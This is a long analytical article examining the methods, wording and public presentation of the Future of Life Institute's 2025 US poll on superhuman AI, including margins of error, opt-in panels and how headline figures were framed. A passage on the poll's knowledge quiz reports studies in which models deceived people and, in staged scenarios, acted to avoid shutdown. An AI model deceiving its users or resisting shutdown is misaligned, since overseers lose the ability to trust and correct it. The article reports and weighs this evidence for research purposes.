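# The Future of Life Institute's 2025 US poll on superintelligence

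## How the survey was done and what respondents were told

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that has worked since 2014 on large-scale risks from powerful technologies, especially artificial intelligence. In October 2025 it published a survey of 2,000 US adults about AI systems that would equal or surpass human experts. FLI announced the results together with its Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter that calls for a ban on developing the more powerful of these systems until certain conditions are met. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% of adults want superhuman AI never developed, or not developed until it is proven safe and controllable, and that 5% support fast, unregulated development. These are the survey's two best-known figures.

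The Future of Life Institute's letter, *Statement on Superintelligence*, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that would last until two conditions hold. Scientists must broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and there must be "strong public buy-in". The survey was meant to measure the second condition. FLI's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), cited the poll as evidence that superintelligence "sorely lacks" public buy-in.

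FLI's survey page is dated 19 October 2025. The press release page is now dated 27 March 2026, although its text begins with "Today" and presents both the letter and the poll as new. News coverage shows that the release came out on 22 October 2025. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) is time-stamped 4:01 UTC that day, which is one minute past midnight in New York. Later that morning, Nolan (2025) reported the letter and the poll together for *Fortune* in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'*.

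Bryson Gillette, which ran the survey, is a political communications firm with a polling arm, BG Insights. Georgetown University's profile of one of the partners, *Rebecca Pearcey*, describes it as a strategic communications and public affairs firm. Its founder, Bill Burton, was a spokesman for Barack Obama's first presidential campaign and then for the White House. Politico called him a "Democratic strategist" in an item reprinted in Bryson Gillette's *News & Insights*. BG Insights works for advocacy groups, foundations, campaigns and corporations. Bryson Gillette's *From Insight to Impact Without the Handoff* offers these clients "precise numbers you can take to media, coalition partners, or policymakers". Both the sponsor and the pollster persuade people for a living, so it is more important that outsiders can inspect the method, although many firms of this kind produce sound polls.

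### The sample and its margin of error

*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a slide deck by the firm Bryson Gillette, describes the survey method on a single slide. The firm interviewed 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It reached them by text message and through a standing panel of survey takers, and everyone answered online. It then adjusted the sample to match the national population by counting answers from underrepresented groups more heavily and those from overrepresented groups less. The reported margin of error is ±2.2 percentage points at the 95% confidence level, and larger for subgroups.

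That figure comes straight from the textbook formula for a simple random sample. If n people answer and a share p of them pick some option, the margin at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Pollsters usually quote the margin of error for p = 0.5, where it is largest. With n = 2,000, it is 1.96 × 0.0112 = 0.0219, or 2.2 points. For a result near 5%, it is about 1 point. For a result near 50% in a subgroup of 300 people, roughly the size of the group that scored lowest on the survey's test of AI knowledge, it is 5.7 points.

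The formula assumes that every respondent counts equally. In a weighted survey, some answers count more than others, so chance affects the result more, as it would in a smaller sample. Statisticians express this loss of precision as a design effect. Dividing the number of interviews by the design effect gives the effective sample size, and the margin of error grows by the square root of the design effect. The polling firm Langer Research Associates uses a design effect of 1.5 as the example in its online calculator, *MoE Machine*, and says many public polls understate their margins of error by leaving the design effect out.

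Bryson Gillette also seems to have made no allowance for weighting, since ±2.2 is exactly what the simple formula gives. The firm has not published its weights, so outsiders can't calculate the correct margin, but other surveys about AI suggest a range. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center reported a design effect of 1.67 for the 1,320 adults in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Two polls of likely voters recruited through web panels imply larger design effects. *AI Toplines* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), has a margin of ±4.2 for 1,007 people, where the simple formula gives ±3.1. FLI's own later poll, *AI Principles* (2026), has a margin of ±4.7 for 1,004 people. The table applies each design effect to 2,000 interviews.

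| Design effect | Origin of the figure | Effective sample | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Simple formula, no allowance for weighting | 2,000 | ±2.2 |
| 1.5 | Worked example, Langer Research Associates | 1,333 | ±2.7 |
| 1.67 | Reported by the Annenberg Public Policy Center | about 1,200 | ±2.8 |
| 1.85 | Implied by the margin from AIPI | about 1,080 | ±3.0 |
| 2.3 | Implied by the 2026 margin from the Future of Life Institute | about 870 | ±3.3 |

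None of these would trouble a result of 64%. The harder problem is whether a margin of error applies to this sample at all.

Bryson Gillette's slide describes all respondents as "randomly selected". Random selection needs a list to select from, and the firm does not identify one. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, sets out what a reader would need to know in AAPOR's *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026). In a probability sample, the pollster draws people from a known list and knows each person's chance of selection. Text messages can meet that standard if the numbers come from a list that covers nearly all adults. If they come from a voter file, the result is a sample of registered voters. (One slide does describe the respondents as "voters", where the rest of the deck has "adults". That may only be a slip.)

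A bigger doubt concerns the panel, because Bryson Gillette does not name it or explain how it finds its members. Some panels recruit by random selection. The Pew Research Center, for example, draws home addresses at random and invites people by post, so nobody can volunteer. Opt-in panels are made up of people who signed up to take surveys, often for a reward. A pollster can pick names at random from an opt-in panel and truthfully call the respondents randomly selected, but they are a random sample of volunteers, and the chance that any given American had of being asked is unknown. Bryson Gillette's panel is more likely to be opt-in, because randomly recruited panels cost much more and pollsters who pay for them usually mention it.

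If the guess is right, AAPOR's guidance rules out a margin of sampling error for this poll. AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023) restricts the measure to probability samples, and Langer (2026), in a talk at the association's conference, quoted its view that reporting one for an opt-in sample "is misleading". The formula covers only chance variation in who is sampled, not how far people who join panels differ from people who don't.

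In 2021 Pew Research Center put the same questions to three probability panels and three opt-in samples, 29,937 adults in all, and found the opt-in samples about half as accurate (*Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*). But Enns and Marshall (2026), in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, argue that random recruitment no longer guarantees an accurate survey. They work for Verasight, a firm that sells both kinds of sample. Courtney Kennedy, who runs Pew's survey methods, accepts in the center's *Q&A* on the future of polling that the two kinds may give similar results when the aim is to measure what all adults think about a given topic.

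That concession applies to FLI's main figure, which measures the opinion of all adults on one topic, but it applies less well to the smaller figures. Kennedy warns that opt-in polls are error-prone on young adults and rare behaviours, partly because of bogus respondents, who click through for the payment and tend to choose positive answers such as "yes" or "approve". The people in FLI's survey who favour developing superhuman AI are a small group that skews young, so their figure is especially prone to such errors. Careless clicking tends to inflate any rare answer, so the true share who want development as fast as possible could well be below 5%. It could also inflate support for any proposal that respondents rated on its own, including proposals for regulation. Pollsters use attention checks to catch bogus respondents, and both AIPI and FLI weighted their 2026 polls by whether respondents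 passed them. Bryson Gillette's method slide mentions no such check.

Election polls give a rough idea of how much error the usual margin misses, because they can be checked against official results. In *Polling Uncertainty, Explained*, Morris compared 10,443 election polls with the results and found that the real uncertainty was about double the reported margin. Doubling FLI's margin gives ±4.4 points, and 64% would still be a clear majority. Some of the error in election polls comes from late deciders and from guesses about who will vote, neither of which matters here. But most voters already know what an election is about, while a survey on superhuman AI has to explain its subject first, and no margin of error includes the effect of that explanation.

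### The two descriptions

Bryson Gillette's deck reproduces both explanations in full. Respondents read the first, which is about 135 words long, before rating the benefits and risks of expert-level AI. It defines expert-level AI as autonomous AI that can "perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks". It gives seven examples of what such a system could do: carry out original research from start to finish, treat patients as well as a specialist, run a company's strategy over several years, write the software behind critical infrastructure, draft binding contracts, teach at university level, and pick up entirely new skills by itself. Respondents then read that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, among others, "are actively working to develop" it. The explanation ends by saying that there is controversy over whether anyone should develop expert-level AI, with proponents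 expecting "many benefits" and critics warning of "significant risks".

The second description, of about 170 words, has the same structure as the first but describes more capable AI. It defines superhuman AI as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". Four of its six examples are discoveries far beyond the reach of human researchers, new technologies across several sciences, solutions to centuries-old unsolved problems in mathematics and philosophy, and running global systems such as shipping better than human institutions do. The other two sound more threatening. One is strategic planning that can "anticipate and outmaneuver human organizations", with a military campaign among the illustrations, and the other is AI that improves itself and designs better AI.

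Respondents read that several companies, including Meta and OpenAI, "have stated that they intend to build" superhuman AI. They then read that many AI researchers believe superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI quickly, "potentially within months or even weeks", because the systems could speed up their own improvement. The first description contains no similar claim. The text cites nobody for it, does not indicate how many researchers "many" means, and does not mention researchers who expect a slower transition. The closing lines again pair proponents' views with critics' views, but in stronger terms ("enormous benefits" and "extreme risks"). This pairing is even-handed in form, but the description as a whole may still push answers one way.

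Neither description contains the word "superintelligence", which FLI uses in its letter and in its publicity for the poll. Whether the survey describes the same thing depends on which of FLI's definitions is used. FLI introduces its statement with AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". That is very close to the survey's wording, because a system that beats all humans at a task also beats the best human performance, and "essentially all" means the same as "virtually all". Hardin's press release uses a weaker definition, AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks". It omits "significantly", and "most" could mean little more than half. A system that narrowly beat every human at 60% of cognitive tasks would be superintelligence under the press release's definition but would fall well short of what survey respondents had in mind.

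Comparing the poll with the statement is therefore fair as far as the definitions go, but interpreting the poll's results through the press release is less fair. Respondents had also just read about self-improvement, outmaneuvering organisations and a transition within weeks, none of which appears in the statement's definition.

### What FLI published

FLI's survey page has a summary and a link to the "full report", which is the slide deck. FLI appears not to have published the questionnaire or the toplines (a list of every question with the percentage for each answer). The deck gives the full wording of some questions, such as "How much do you know about AI technology?", but for the central question, on whether and when anyone should develop these systems, it gives only a caption, "Opinion on how advanced AI should be developed".

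AAPOR's disclosure list calls for the exact wording of questions and of anything presented beforehand that might influence the answers, the number of interviews from each source, the panel's supplier, the weighting variables, and the data quality checks. Bryson Gillette published the two descriptions, which many pollsters would have left out, but not the other items. The list is only a point of comparison, because the current version is newer than the survey and, according to AAPOR's *Transparency Initiative*, pollsters join the scheme behind it voluntarily.

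FLI could have disclosed more about the survey. Bullfinch Group polled 2,000 adults about AI safety in the same month that FLI's fieldwork began, and its *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) gives the wording of its questions with the totals underneath. FLI did the same for its February 2026 poll, publishing 16 pages of toplines with the questions numbered in sequence.

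The missing question order matters most for the October survey. Respondents rated long lists of benefits and risks, and one of the risks was the "potential extinction of humanity". The deck shows those ratings well before the results on whether superhuman AI should be developed. If the questionnaire used the same order, respondents had already considered extinction, and the end of disease and scarcity, when they answered that question. But the deck may be arranged for its readers and not follow the order of the questionnaire.

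## What the figures measure

Sixty-four percent of US adults oppose developing superhuman AI under present conditions. This combines the 30% who think nobody should ever develop it with the 34% who would allow it once it is confirmed that it can be controlled and made safe. Both shares appear in *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, an article in Transformer, an AI news site whose publisher receives donations from FLI. Hardin's press release describes the whole 64% as wanting scientific agreement on safety first, although nearly half of them chose "never".

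Bryson Gillette calls these two groups together "not bought in". It calls people "bought in" if they want development through normal business processes or as quickly as possible, and "ambiguous" if they took a position between "bought in" and "not bought in".

| Position | Superhuman AI | Expert-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 30% | 17% |
| Develop it only after confirmation of control and safety | 34% | 40% |
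| **Not bought in (sum of the two rows above)** | **64%** | **57%** |
| **Ambiguous** | **16%** | **22%** |
| Develop it through normal business processes (by subtraction) | about 11% | about 12% |
| Develop it as quickly as possible | 5% | 5% |
| **Bought in (sum of the two rows above)** | **16%** | **17%** |
| Remainder, presumably "not sure" | about 4% | about 4% |

The 5% in FLI's headline includes only the people who chose "as quickly as possible". About 11% more would let companies develop superhuman AI through normal business processes, so about 16% support developing it, which is roughly three times the headline figure but still a small minority.

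Two of the pollster's figures for expert-level AI don't match the table. One slide shows 56% not bought in, probably because of rounding. The executive summary gives the share who are bought in as "just under 1-in-10", but two later slides show 17%, which is just under one in five, so the summary probably contains a typing error.

Respondents were warier of superhuman AI than of expert-level AI, entirely because more of them answered "never". That share was 13 points higher for superhuman AI, while the share who would wait for confirmation was 6 points lower.

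The pollster could also have grouped the answers differently. The 34% who want confirmation first accept superhuman AI in principle. Adding them to the "bought in" group gives 50% who would allow it at some point, against 30% who never would. For expert-level AI, the split is 57% to 17%. Neither grouping is wrong, but "not bought in" combines people who want a permanent ban with people who want a safety test. Some of those who want a test may have in mind one that no developer could pass soon.

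### The other 64%, and the 73%

The survey produced a second 64% figure, which matches the first by coincidence. The first comes from a question about superhuman AI alone and describes people's overall position on it. For the second, respondents rated several approaches to developing "advanced AI", the pollster's umbrella term for both levels, on a scale from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose". The Future of Life Institute reports that 64% supported one of these approaches, an "immediate pause" on development until the technology is proven safe.

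The difference matters because the pause would also stop expert-level AI. On the main question, only 57% of adults said that expert-level AI should wait for confirmation of safety or never be developed, so at least 7% must have supported the pause without giving either answer.

The 73% comes from the same set of ratings and is the share who supported "slow, heavily regulated" development. Twelve percent opposed it, and the other 15% were neutral or unsure. Support was about as high for regulation "like pharmaceuticals", with extensive testing before deployment.

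Respondents could support as many approaches as they liked. If 73% supported heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause, at least 37% supported both (73 + 64 − 100). These are compatible, since a country could pause first and then go slowly. Pharmaceutical-style testing is harder to reconcile with "regulation like software", which came third overall, ahead of the pause, because most software reaches the public without official approval. Yet by the same arithmetic, more than a third of adults must have supported both. The 73% is best read as the share who find heavy regulation acceptable. It does not show how many would choose it over lighter regulation.

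### Reasons, expectations and trust

Respondents rated each possible benefit as a good or bad reason to develop the technology, and each risk as a good or bad reason not to. For expert-level AI, curing diseases rated highest of all the benefits and risks, with 83% calling it a good reason. Access to education and healthcare regardless of location or income followed at 75%, and economic growth at 70%. The highest-rated risk was systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways, at 64%.

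For superhuman AI, the top benefit, solving all major scientific challenges, reached 67%, and the top two risks, human extinction and AI that becomes impossible to control, reached 66% each. The average rating for a benefit fell from 68% for expert-level AI to 60% for superhuman AI, while the average for a risk rose only from 62% to 65%. The comparison is rough because the lists differ, but it suggests that people were more cautious about superhuman AI mainly because its benefits appealed to them less. Only 58% considered "Ending disease, aging, and death" a good reason, 25 points below curing diseases on the expert-level list.

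Five of the six risks of superhuman AI scored between 64% and 66%, a spread that chance alone could produce. The poll therefore gives little support to FLI's claim that extinction, replacement and concentration of power are the top reasons against development.

The scale may also have confused some people. Twenty-three percent rated extinction a "bad" reason not to develop superhuman AI. Some of them presumably think extinction is too unlikely to count. Others may have clicked "very bad" because extinction would be very bad, in which case the 66% figure is too low.

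Three-quarters of respondents think someone will develop expert-level AI, and 15% think something will prevent it. For superhuman AI, the figures are 67% and 23%. FLI reports that 49% expect expert-level AI within two years and 49% expect superhuman AI within five. FLI and Bryson Gillette describe these same answers differently. FLI calls superhuman AI "slightly farther off", while Bryson Gillette calls the expected timeline "much longer".

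Few respondents thought that expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI, although they had just read in the description that many researchers consider this possible within months or weeks. At least on this point, their answers did not simply follow it.

About two-thirds of respondents put the chance that advanced AI will cause "significant harm to humanity" at 61% or more, and half thought it very likely. The question was conditional on developers proceeding without proper safeguards, so the answers are not forecasts of what will happen. But around half of respondents thought companies would develop expert-level AI with minimal safeguards, which is close to that condition.

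Respondents put international scientific organizations first when asked who should decide whether and how to develop these systems. National regulatory agencies were close behind, and independent scientific organizations were third. Technology companies came fourth for both levels of AI. University researchers came first on a separate question about whose guidance on AI safety people would trust most, but one in five adults would trust nobody. That answer was most common among people who had never used AI (35%).

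### Differences by age, sex and party

Bryson Gillette describes each camp by its make-up, and these figures are easy to misread. Men are 66% of those bought in to superhuman AI. This does not mean that 66% of men are bought in. To get the share of men who are, multiply the size of the camp by the share of it that is male, then divide by the share of all adults who are male, which is about 49%:

16% × 0.66 / 0.49 ≈ 22%

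The same calculation gives about 11% for women. Men are therefore about twice as likely as women to be bought in, but as a group they are still far from favoring development. Women make up 55% of the people who are not bought in, so about 69% of women and 59% of men are in that group.

Age matters about as much. People aged 55 and over make up 45% of the "not bought in" group but a little under 40% of American adults, so roughly three in four people in that age group are not bought in, compared with somewhat under six in ten younger adults. People aged 18 to 34 make up 39% of the "bought in" group. By the same method, about a fifth of people that age are bought in.

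Party differences are harder to work out because the pollster does not give the share of Republicans in the sample. Republicans make up 47% of the "bought in" group, so bought-in Republicans are about 7.5% of all adults. If Republicans are between 30% and 45% of the sample, then between a sixth and a quarter of them are bought in. The "not bought in" group is ideologically similar to adults overall. Heavily regulated development was the most popular approach among both Republicans and Democrats, while independents slightly preferred the pharmaceutical model. Opposition to superhuman AI in this survey crosses party lines, though the few people enthusiastic about it lean Republican.

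### The knowledge quiz

Bryson Gillette also tested what people knew about AI. Respondents saw a list of abilities and said whether AI already has each one, will gain it within some number of years, or never will. The firm grouped respondents by number of correct answers: 12 to 16 counted as high (24% of respondents), 8 to 11 as moderate (61%) and 0 to 7 as low (15%). The three groups' views on superhuman AI differed considerably.

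| View of superhuman AI | High score | Moderate score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not bought in | 72% | 64% | 49% |
| Ambiguous | 13% | 16% | 20% |
| Bought in | 13% | 15% | 23% |

The matching table for expert-level AI contains an error. It shows 71% of high scorers as not bought in, 20% as ambiguous and 18% as bought in, which adds up to 109%. The 71% is probably wrong, because the three groups average to the reported 57% only if about 62% of high scorers were not bought in, which would also bring the column to 100%. If 62% is correct, high scorers were only slightly warier of expert-level AI than moderate scorers, 58% of whom were not bought in.

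Self-rated knowledge shows the opposite pattern. Respondents who call their knowledge of AI advanced or expert are over-represented among the "bought in", the camp that favors superhuman AI. They make up 36% of that camp, and daily AI users make up 42%. Bryson Gillette notes that people who claim experience with AI tend to hold similar views to low scorers on the quiz. Some of them may overrate their knowledge, and people who work with a technology may like it more or have a stake in it. Careless respondents could also contribute, since someone who clicks at random may claim expertise, fail the quiz and favor fast development.

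Two of the answers the quiz counts as correct are that AI can already deceive people and that it can already act to prevent its own shutdown. Just under half of respondents got the first right, and fewer got the second. These abilities are two of the main reasons people give for fearing advanced AI. Someone who already distrusts AI may guess both answers correctly without knowing anything about the research, while someone who thinks such stories are hype will get both wrong. The scores therefore partly reflect the attitude toward AI that the pollster compares them with.

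One reply is that these poll questions were about facts, and that evidence supported the answers. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) covers 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025, roughly those that existed when the poll took place. Three of the six reviewers work at FLI. The reviewers found several independent demonstrations of strategic deception, in which a model induces false beliefs in pursuit of a goal, and two studies of self-preservation. In one of these two, Lynch and colleagues put 16 major models into staged crises and found models that acted to avoid shutdown.

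But Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence for both properties as only "weakly plausible", the lower of their two positive grades. This means that supporting evidence exists but has serious limitations, not that the danger is unlikely. In the shutdown scenarios, a model could preserve its goal only through harmful action, so the models may have been solving the problem they were given or playing a role. Most of the deception studies prompted or strongly guided the model.

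Two other reviews from 2026 are similarly cautious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes "growing experimental evidence of deceptive capabilities" but finds too little evidence to tell whether today's capabilities would lead to a loss of human control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists attempted self-preservation among behaviors seen in controlled experiments "under specific circumstances".

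The reply mostly defends the answer key well. The quiz asked what AI can do, and a laboratory demonstration is enough to show that AI can do something, regardless of why the model did it. The reply defends the comparison between high and low scorers less well, because a question with a correct answer can still be easier for worried people to get right.

Two items out of 16 could move a person from 11 correct answers to 13, and so from moderate to high, but they could not turn a low scorer into a high one. On some other items, the correct answer is skeptical of AI, such as that it cannot feel genuine emotions or run a successful company. High scorers were also more enthusiastic about some benefits. Curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI according to 91% of them and 68% of low scorers. For superhuman AI, though, the two groups differ by an average of 8 percentage points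 on the benefits and 25 on the risks. The widest gap is on extinction, which 79% of high scorers and 48% of low scorers called a good reason not to develop it.

Age may explain part of this, since almost half of the high scorers are 55 or older, and older people are generally warier of superhuman AI. Education offers a rough check, because high scorers are more often college graduates. If knowledge alone made people cautious, graduates should be over-represented among the not bought in. But that group has about the same education as adults overall, and the bought in are slightly more educated. Bryson Gillette could separate these effects by rescoring the quiz without the deception and shutdown items and comparing people of the same age. Until someone does, the gap between 72% and 49% is weak evidence that learning about AI makes people more cautious.

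## Does the wording support the conclusions drawn from it?

FLI can make its argument with weaker poll results than its publicity suggests. The Statement on Superintelligence would prohibit development until there is strong public buy-in, so FLI only has to show that strong buy-in is missing, not that most Americans want a ban. The poll is lopsided on that question, with 64% of adults against developing superhuman AI under present conditions and 16% for it. Even if everyone in the "ambiguous" group became supporters, only about a third of adults would be in favor.

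FLI's public claims go further. The headline of Hardin's press release ends "as Poll Shows Americans Don't Want It", and the text reports 5% support for "the current status quo of unregulated development". Max Tegmark, FLI's president, made a stronger claim in the same release, that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He repeated the 95% figure in his opening statement in a podcast debate, Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*.

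News outlets repeated these claims with little change. In *Fortune*, Nolan repeated the 5% with FLI's "status quo" description and quoted Tegmark's 95%. Nolan also reported that 64% opposed superintelligence "until it's provably safe and controllable". Like the press release, this leaves out the "never" answers. Transformer, whose publisher FLI funds, gave the 30% and the 34% separately but described the 5% as people "in favour of unregulated development". It compared this figure with the share who backed strong regulation, as if the two were opposite answers to one question. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* was more careful, reporting that about two in three adults think nobody should create superintelligence, "at least until it is proven safe and controllable".

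Nobody seems to have published a critique of this poll's wording, although other AI polls have drawn complaints. *Polling as Propaganda*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, criticizes a Blue Rose Research survey that made respondents choose between helping American workers, even if it limited tech companies' profits, and helping tech companies, even if it eliminated jobs. ITIF calls this a false choice and also objects that Blue Rose led with its most alarming number. FLI's poll contains nothing as loaded as that question, but the second objection applies to it, since FLI led with the 5% and not the 16%. Comparing FLI's claims with Bryson Gillette's slides reveals other problems.

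### The effect of the descriptions

The description of superhuman AI included organizations being outmaneuvered, a jump within weeks and "extreme risks". This could have pushed people toward caution, especially those who had never thought about the subject and had little else to go on.

But the same text mentions "enormous benefits", and respondents rated reasons for and against developing superhuman AI. 53% of them considered even the least popular of the six benefits a good reason to develop it.

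The survey's milder description of expert-level AI provides a rough check on the effect of the wording. Even with that description, 57% of adults did not support expert-level AI, compared with 64% for superhuman AI. If the scarier description of superhuman AI explains the whole 7-point difference, a majority would still not have supported it under milder wording. The wording's effect is probably smaller than that, because superhuman AI is also more powerful and gives people more to worry about.

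This check is weaker if respondents read both descriptions before answering either policy question, as the order of the slides suggests, because the second description could then have affected their answers about expert-level AI too. The check also can't detect a bias that both descriptions share. For example, both name well-known technology companies as the developers, and the Future of Life Institute cites a Pew survey in which 59% of adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Some respondents may have been rejecting Meta and OpenAI more than the technology. But these companies are trying to build it, and a poll that left this out would measure opinion about a less realistic case.

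FLI could have tested whether the descriptions affected people's answers. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* explains the usual method, which is to write two versions and give each to a random half of the sample. With 1,000 people per version, chance alone would rarely make the results differ by more than about 4 points.

The same test applies to question order, which can matter as much as wording. In December 2008, Pew found that 88% of Americans who had just rated President Bush's performance were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, compared with 78% of those who had not. A 10-point effect would lower FLI's 64% to 54%.

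### A condition that is easy to accept

The 34% who would wait for confirmation of safety chose an answer that doesn't specify the downsides of waiting, who would judge safety, or what standard of proof would apply. It could mean anything from a few months of testing by the developer to a guarantee that no existing method could provide.

Leaving a policy's drawbacks out of a poll question can change the results substantially. In January 2003, 68% of Americans told Pew Research Center that they favored military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule. Only 43% favored it when the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties. FLI's question apparently did not mention that waiting for confirmation might delay cures or help a rival country. But respondents had probably just rated such benefits, and the answer options in favor of development did not mention drawbacks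 either.

Assuming the 30% who chose "never" would not change their minds, the "not bought in" share would fall below half only if more than two in five of the people who want confirmation moved to another camp. For supporters to draw level, about 70% of that group would have to become supporters. FLI might therefore lose its majority if the question spelled out the downsides, but a lot of people would have to change their minds before the poll showed anything like strong buy-in.

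The answer options may also overlap, though Pew advises pollsters to make them mutually exclusive. Someone who thinks companies already check their products for safety as part of normal business could honestly choose either "normal business processes" or the option calling for confirmation first. The exact wording might have prevented this, but FLI has not published it.

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, raised a related objection to the Statement on Superintelligence, though not to the poll. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* collects the exchange that followed. Ball wrote that he would have stayed silent if the statement had simply said "we shouldn't do this ever". He was concerned about the "until proven safe" part because he did not see how existing research could continue under such a rule.

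Ball gave two reasons in the debate that Shapira hosted. The first was that regulators rarely ask anyone to prove a negative. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, makes a manufacturer prove that a plane's turbines and other parts meet particular standards, but not that the plane will never crash. The second was that nobody can find out whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it. A ban would therefore need an exception for some approved group of researchers, and that group would hold a monopoly that could be dangerous in itself.

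Tegmark answered that AI companies should, like drug companies, measure the harms and benefits and then persuade independent experts that the benefits are greater. This standard requires a limit on risk, not proof of safety. He gave the example of nuclear power, where a company must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it can start building. Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, also doubts that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe, and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level.

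Other replies defended the vagueness. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, guessed that the drafters had added the condition as a compromise to attract people like Ball. The blogger Scott Alexander argued that people can establish a shared concern first and work out specific plans later. Tegmark told Ball that the vagueness was deliberate, for much the same reason. Nathan Labenz, another signatory, introduced the debate for The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence* and conceded Ball's point that it will not be easy to turn the statement into effective policy.

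The defense of vagueness works better for the statement than for the poll. A petition can leave the details for later because it is meant to show that many people share a goal. A poll is meant to find out what people think, and the 34% may agree on little beyond the word "safe". Ball's phrase fits the poll better than the statement. Poll respondents rated an "immediate pause" until safety is proven, while the statement calls for scientific consensus and does not mention proof.

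### The 5% and the 95%

The Future of Life Institute treats the 5% who want superhuman AI "as quickly as possible" as the supporters of the status quo, on the grounds that the leading companies openly say they are "racing" to human-level systems and beyond. That is a fair description of the companies' pace, but another answer option, "normal business processes", is the more natural choice for anyone content with how companies develop AI now.

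FLI added the word "unregulated". The answer concerns speed, and a person could want superhuman AI quickly but under strict rules. People also disagree about whether the status quo is unregulated. In the debate, Tegmark said that the US had more regulations on sandwiches than on superintelligence, which a company could release without meeting any safety standard. Ball replied that companies were already liable in civil court for physical harm and property loss, though he accepted that liability works badly when the damage exceeds what any company could pay.

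The survey did ask about something close to unregulated development. One of the approaches that respondents rated was "unrestricted development", and Bryson Gillette lists the groups most likely to support it:

| Group | Support "unrestricted development" |
|---|---|
| AI and machine-learning workers | 52% |
| People who claim advanced or expert knowledge of AI | 46% |
| Tech workers | 39% |
| Daily AI users | 39% |
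| Low scorers on the knowledge quiz | 39% |

Low scorers are 15% of the sample, so the supporters among them make up almost 6% of all adults (0.39 × 0.15 = 0.0585). That group alone is larger than the 5% whom FLI describes as supporting unregulated development.

Tegmark's 95% includes everyone who did not choose "as quickly as possible", even people who chose normal business processes, gave ambiguous answers or were unsure. Only 64% gave an answer that rules out development for now. By the same method, one could claim that 70% of Americans don't want a permanent ban, because only 30% chose "never".

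The phrase "don't want" in the claim is also ambiguous. It is literally true of people who have no opinion about a race, but most readers will take the claim to mean that 95% are against one.

Neither description mentions a race. The closest item in the survey was "competing with other countries", which 59% of respondents considered a good reason to develop superhuman AI. That result is hard to reconcile with near-universal opposition to racing, although a race between companies differs from a race between countries, and someone can accept a reason for doing something and still decide against it. The poll much better supports the milder claim Tegmark made later in the debate, that "most people actually don't want an uncontrolled race to superintelligence".

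### Yes-saying and the support for regulation

Respondents rated one proposal at a time, with 73% supporting heavy regulation and 64% supporting an immediate pause. Questions like this are open to acquiescence, the tendency of some people to agree with whatever a pollster puts to them. *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options* (Saris, Revilla and colleagues, 2010) cites more than five decades of research documenting this tendency in agree/disagree questions. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Tipping scales* puts the share of habitual yes-sayers at roughly 10%. FLI's support/oppose scale differs slightly from an agree/disagree scale, but it has the same main weakness because a respondent could approve of every proposal.

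Some of the answers look odd. 52% of AI and machine-learning workers supported unrestricted development, yet the approach they supported most was heavily regulated development. Since more than half supported each, some must have supported both. But the overlap could be small, and the poll probably included few of these workers.

Low scorers on the quiz show a similar pattern. Thirty-nine percent of them supported unrestricted development, while the group's two most popular approaches were heavy regulation and an immediate pause. Pew Research Center reports that less informed people are more prone to acquiescence, a tendency to say yes, but low scorers did not show this tendency elsewhere in the survey. On 24 of the 25 benefits and risks, they were less likely than adults overall to answer that it was a good reason.

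Careless clicking fits better. Two of the scale's six answers, which included "not sure", expressed support, so someone clicking at random would support any proposal a third of the time, which is not far from 39%.

Neither problem is likely to overturn the main results on regulation. If 10% of respondents supported every proposal regardless of its content, support among everyone else would be (73 − 10) / 90, or 70%, for heavy regulation and (64 − 10) / 90, or 60%, for the pause. Acquiescence should matter even less for the other 64% figure, the share who did not support superhuman AI, because that question asked people to choose between positions. Pew recommends this format because it reduces acquiescence.

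Pollsters who use ratings can guard against yes-saying by including opposite statements. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) describes a survey that asked people whether they supported government regulation that slows down AI development and, separately, whether they opposed it. The researchers reversed the scores on the second question before averaging, so the two answers cancelled out for anyone who agreed with both. Bryson Gillette's list already contains a near-opposite pair, so the firm could report how many people supported both heavy regulation and unrestricted development.

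The 73% item also combines two questions, which Pew advises against. Respondents rated development that was both "slow" and "heavily regulated", so people who want strict rules but no delay had no clear way to answer. It is unclear how much of the 73% reflects a wish for rules and how much a wish for delay, but FLI drops "slow" from its headline finding and reports the result as support for "robust regulation".

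### The 64% and the statement

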